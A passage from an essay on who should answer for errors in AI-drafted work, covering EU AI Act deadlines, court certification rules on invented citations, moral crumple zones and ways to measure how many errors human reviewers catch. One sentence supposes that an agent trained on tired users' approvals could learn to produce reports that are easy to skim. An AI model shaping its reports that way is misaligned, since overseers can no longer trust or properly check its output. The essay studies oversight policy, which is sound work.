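Neither article applies yet. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amending law delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and by 12 months for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the Annex III uses. The date for products is 2 August 2028. Drafting a legal brief or ordinary software is generally not a high-risk use, so Article 4 is the only one of the three that will apply to most of that work.

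### The case for a personal duty

Supporters of a personal duty argue that a named person has a reason to check. If a whole department is responsible, each member can assume that someone else has read the draft, as the five lawyers in *Lexos v. Overstock* seem to have done. The students in Skitka's experiment made fewer errors when they expected to answer for their accuracy. The person who signs can also lose a professional licence.

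The reviewer often knows things that nobody could put into a procedure. In the Dutch-language study, a clinician changed the advice about a norovirus test because of what they knew about the patient. An employer can make that knowledge easier to use, but only the person who has it can notice that a draft conflicts with it.

A personal duty can even give an employee some power over the employer. A junior lawyer who must certify that she has opened every case may still give in to a partner who wants the brief filed in ten minutes, but she has a good reason to refuse, because the partner cannot waive the rule.

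Courts also deal with many people who have no employer involved in the case. Someone who uses a chatbot to write an appeal at home has no compliance department, and the court has little power over the company that made the chatbot. A rule that applies to whoever signs the filing covers this person as well as a partner in a large firm.

Some people who favour personal responsibility oppose extra rules for AI. Law Week Colorado's *Rule 11 Is enough*, a lawyer's opinion piece, objects to orders that make lawyers label which words came from AI, because the client pays for the time spent sorting the text without getting a better brief. Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence* reports that one federal judge, Fuentes, withdrew an AI order as slightly burdensome and no longer necessary. The objection to labels is convincing, because knowing which words an AI wrote doesn't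 show whether they are true. It is weaker against a certificate that names the checks someone has to do.

### The case for an organisational duty

A reviewer has little control over the number of errors that escape, which is N × e × (1 − s). The employer decides how many outputs there are (N) and chooses the AI system, which largely determines the share that are wrong (e). The reviewer influences only the catch rate (s), and even that depends on the time and tools the employer provides. If the workload leaves time to read only half of the outputs, the threat of punishment cannot make the reviewer find the errors in the other half.

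*Moral Crumple Zones*, a 2019 article by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes what happens to people in this position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which many accounts blamed on the operators. A control-room light had misled them because it showed only that the system had sent a signal to close a valve, and the valve was still open.

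Elish's idea fits some reviewers of AI much better than others. Rollo could have opened the opinions he cited, so he was not blamed for something beyond his control. A doctor who misses a wrong dose because the hospital allows 20 seconds per reply is much more like the operators at Three Mile Island. Before punishing a reviewer, a regulator or court should therefore find out whether a careful person could have caught the error with the time and information available.

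In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect of them. He argues that the policies also do harm, because having a human involved makes a faulty algorithm seem safe and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility.

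Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for the decision at all and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Green's claim about human ability is too broad to cover everything that people now check. A lawyer with a legal database can find practically every invented case. The claim holds up better for the advice he was mainly concerned with, such as a prediction of whether a defendant will commit another crime, where the reviewer has no source that settles the matter. But his demand for evidence makes sense in both situations, because a check that works could meet it.

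In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi apply a similar argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves. They argue that guidelines and warning messages leave oversight almost entirely to users, who must simultaneously pursue their own goal, approve the agent's actions and foresee the consequences. They say developers should therefore build in support, such as limits on what an agent may do without approval and automatic checks of anything that needs no judgement. Employers should provide breaks, rotate people between tasks, and bar people from giving approvals they benefit from.

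Better explanations and logs help, but they can't solve the problem on their own, because no screen design can give a rest to someone who has been approving actions all day. Employers therefore need duties of their own. Poor checking may also spread beyond one workplace. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agent may learn to produce reports that are easy to skim. The paper raises this as a possible danger but does not show it happening.

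Mitchell and her co-authors did not test their proposals together, and the evidence for the individual measures is mixed.

### What changes at the moment of checking

A rule prevents an error only if it changes what someone does when reviewing the draft, or if another check stops the draft later. The table applies this test to the main rules and shows whether each one requires anyone to measure the catch rate.

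| Rule | Who has the duty | What changes during the check | Must anyone measure the catch rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth Circuit | The person filing | Has to certify specific checks by a human | No |
| Florida | The signer | No new step, but the signature vouches for every authority | No |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Providers and deployers | Nothing directly, because the learning happens beforehand | No |
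| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers | The reviewer can interpret, override and stop the system; two people confirm some biometric matches | No |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers | The reviewer has training, authority and support | No |

The Tenth Circuit's certificate changes the most for an ordinary reviewer, because it lists the checks just before filing. That may work better than a general reminder of responsibility, which did not make people check more in the experiment by Kupfer and colleagues. But the certificate is not a system-level control, since someone can sign it without opening a single case. A court could instead have its filing system return any brief that cites a case the system cannot find, though lawyers might then leave that check to the court.

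None of these rules requires anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. The AI Act comes closest, because Article 15 makes providers of high-risk systems state how accurate the system is, but this describes the AI's errors and not the reviewer's ability to find them. Article 14 doesn't require a test of reviewers, though a regulator could argue that without one, nobody knows whether people can oversee a system "effectively".

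Without a measurement, it will be hard to tell whether a rule has worked. Henderson reports that Damien Charlotin has seen fewer cases of invented citations worldwide this year and attributes this to greater awareness and better models. But Charlotin's own list grew by about five cases a day for much of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a decline. If cases do fall after January, the cause could be better models rather than the Tenth Circuit's rule.

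Mitchell and her co-authors suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. Employers could also watch for reviews that get quicker while the approval rate stays the same. They warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the data to judge performance. People may also learn to do well on the measure without checking better. For instance, an employer that needs a high score to satisfy a regulator has a reason to plant errors that are easy to spot.

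Requiring evidence would also show how little exists. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight is conceptual or uses artificial tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real work. An agency following Green's proposal today would often have to run the first study of its own procedure.

### Paperwork and small firms

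Critics of organisational duties reply that companies will meet them by producing documents. A firm can write a policy, buy an online course and file the attendance list without giving anyone more time to check. Rollo's firm avoided a penalty because of safeguards that had not stopped the brief. If courts excuse firms for having written safeguards, firms have more reason to write them than to find out whether they work.

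A reviewer's duty can turn into paperwork as easily as an employer's, since a reviewer can sign a certificate without checking the work. Rules can address this in both cases by asking for evidence that is hard to produce without doing the check. A reviewer could give the passage that supports each claim, and an employer could give the results of a test with planted errors.

Small firms have a more serious objection, because they may have nobody else to do a second check. Suppose a solo lawyer files 100 briefs a year, each citing 15 authorities, and a second reviewer needs four minutes per authority. The second check takes 100 hours a year, or $5,000 at $50 an hour. A large firm pays the same per brief, but it already employs people who could do the work. An automatic look-up would remove part of the cost, and two solo lawyers could check each other's briefs if their clients agreed.

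Measuring the catch rate is much harder for a small firm. As a rough guide, the number of planted errors needed is

4 × s × (1 − s) ÷ w²

where w is the acceptable margin of error. To estimate a catch rate of about 60% to within 10 percentage points, an organisation needs about 96 planted errors. At six minutes each, checking them takes nearly ten hours. A hospital with 48 doctors could give each of them two. The lawyer would have to check all 96 alone, and pay someone else to plant them.

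A workable rule could leave small firms with the duty to do specific checks and give the duty to measure how well checking works to organisations large enough to do it, including the providers of the tools small firms use. A provider could test its tool and a recommended way of checking with reviewers from many small firms, then publish the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. The results would not show how careful any one lawyer is, but they would give the lawyer a tested procedure.

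An organisation's size matters when regulators write these duties, as Article 4 of the AI Act shows. 9am.works, a site for freelancers, points out that a freelancer who drafts a client proposal with an AI assistant counts as a deployer, with or without staff. Someone who works alone is both the organisation and the reviewer, so it makes no difference which of the two has the duty.
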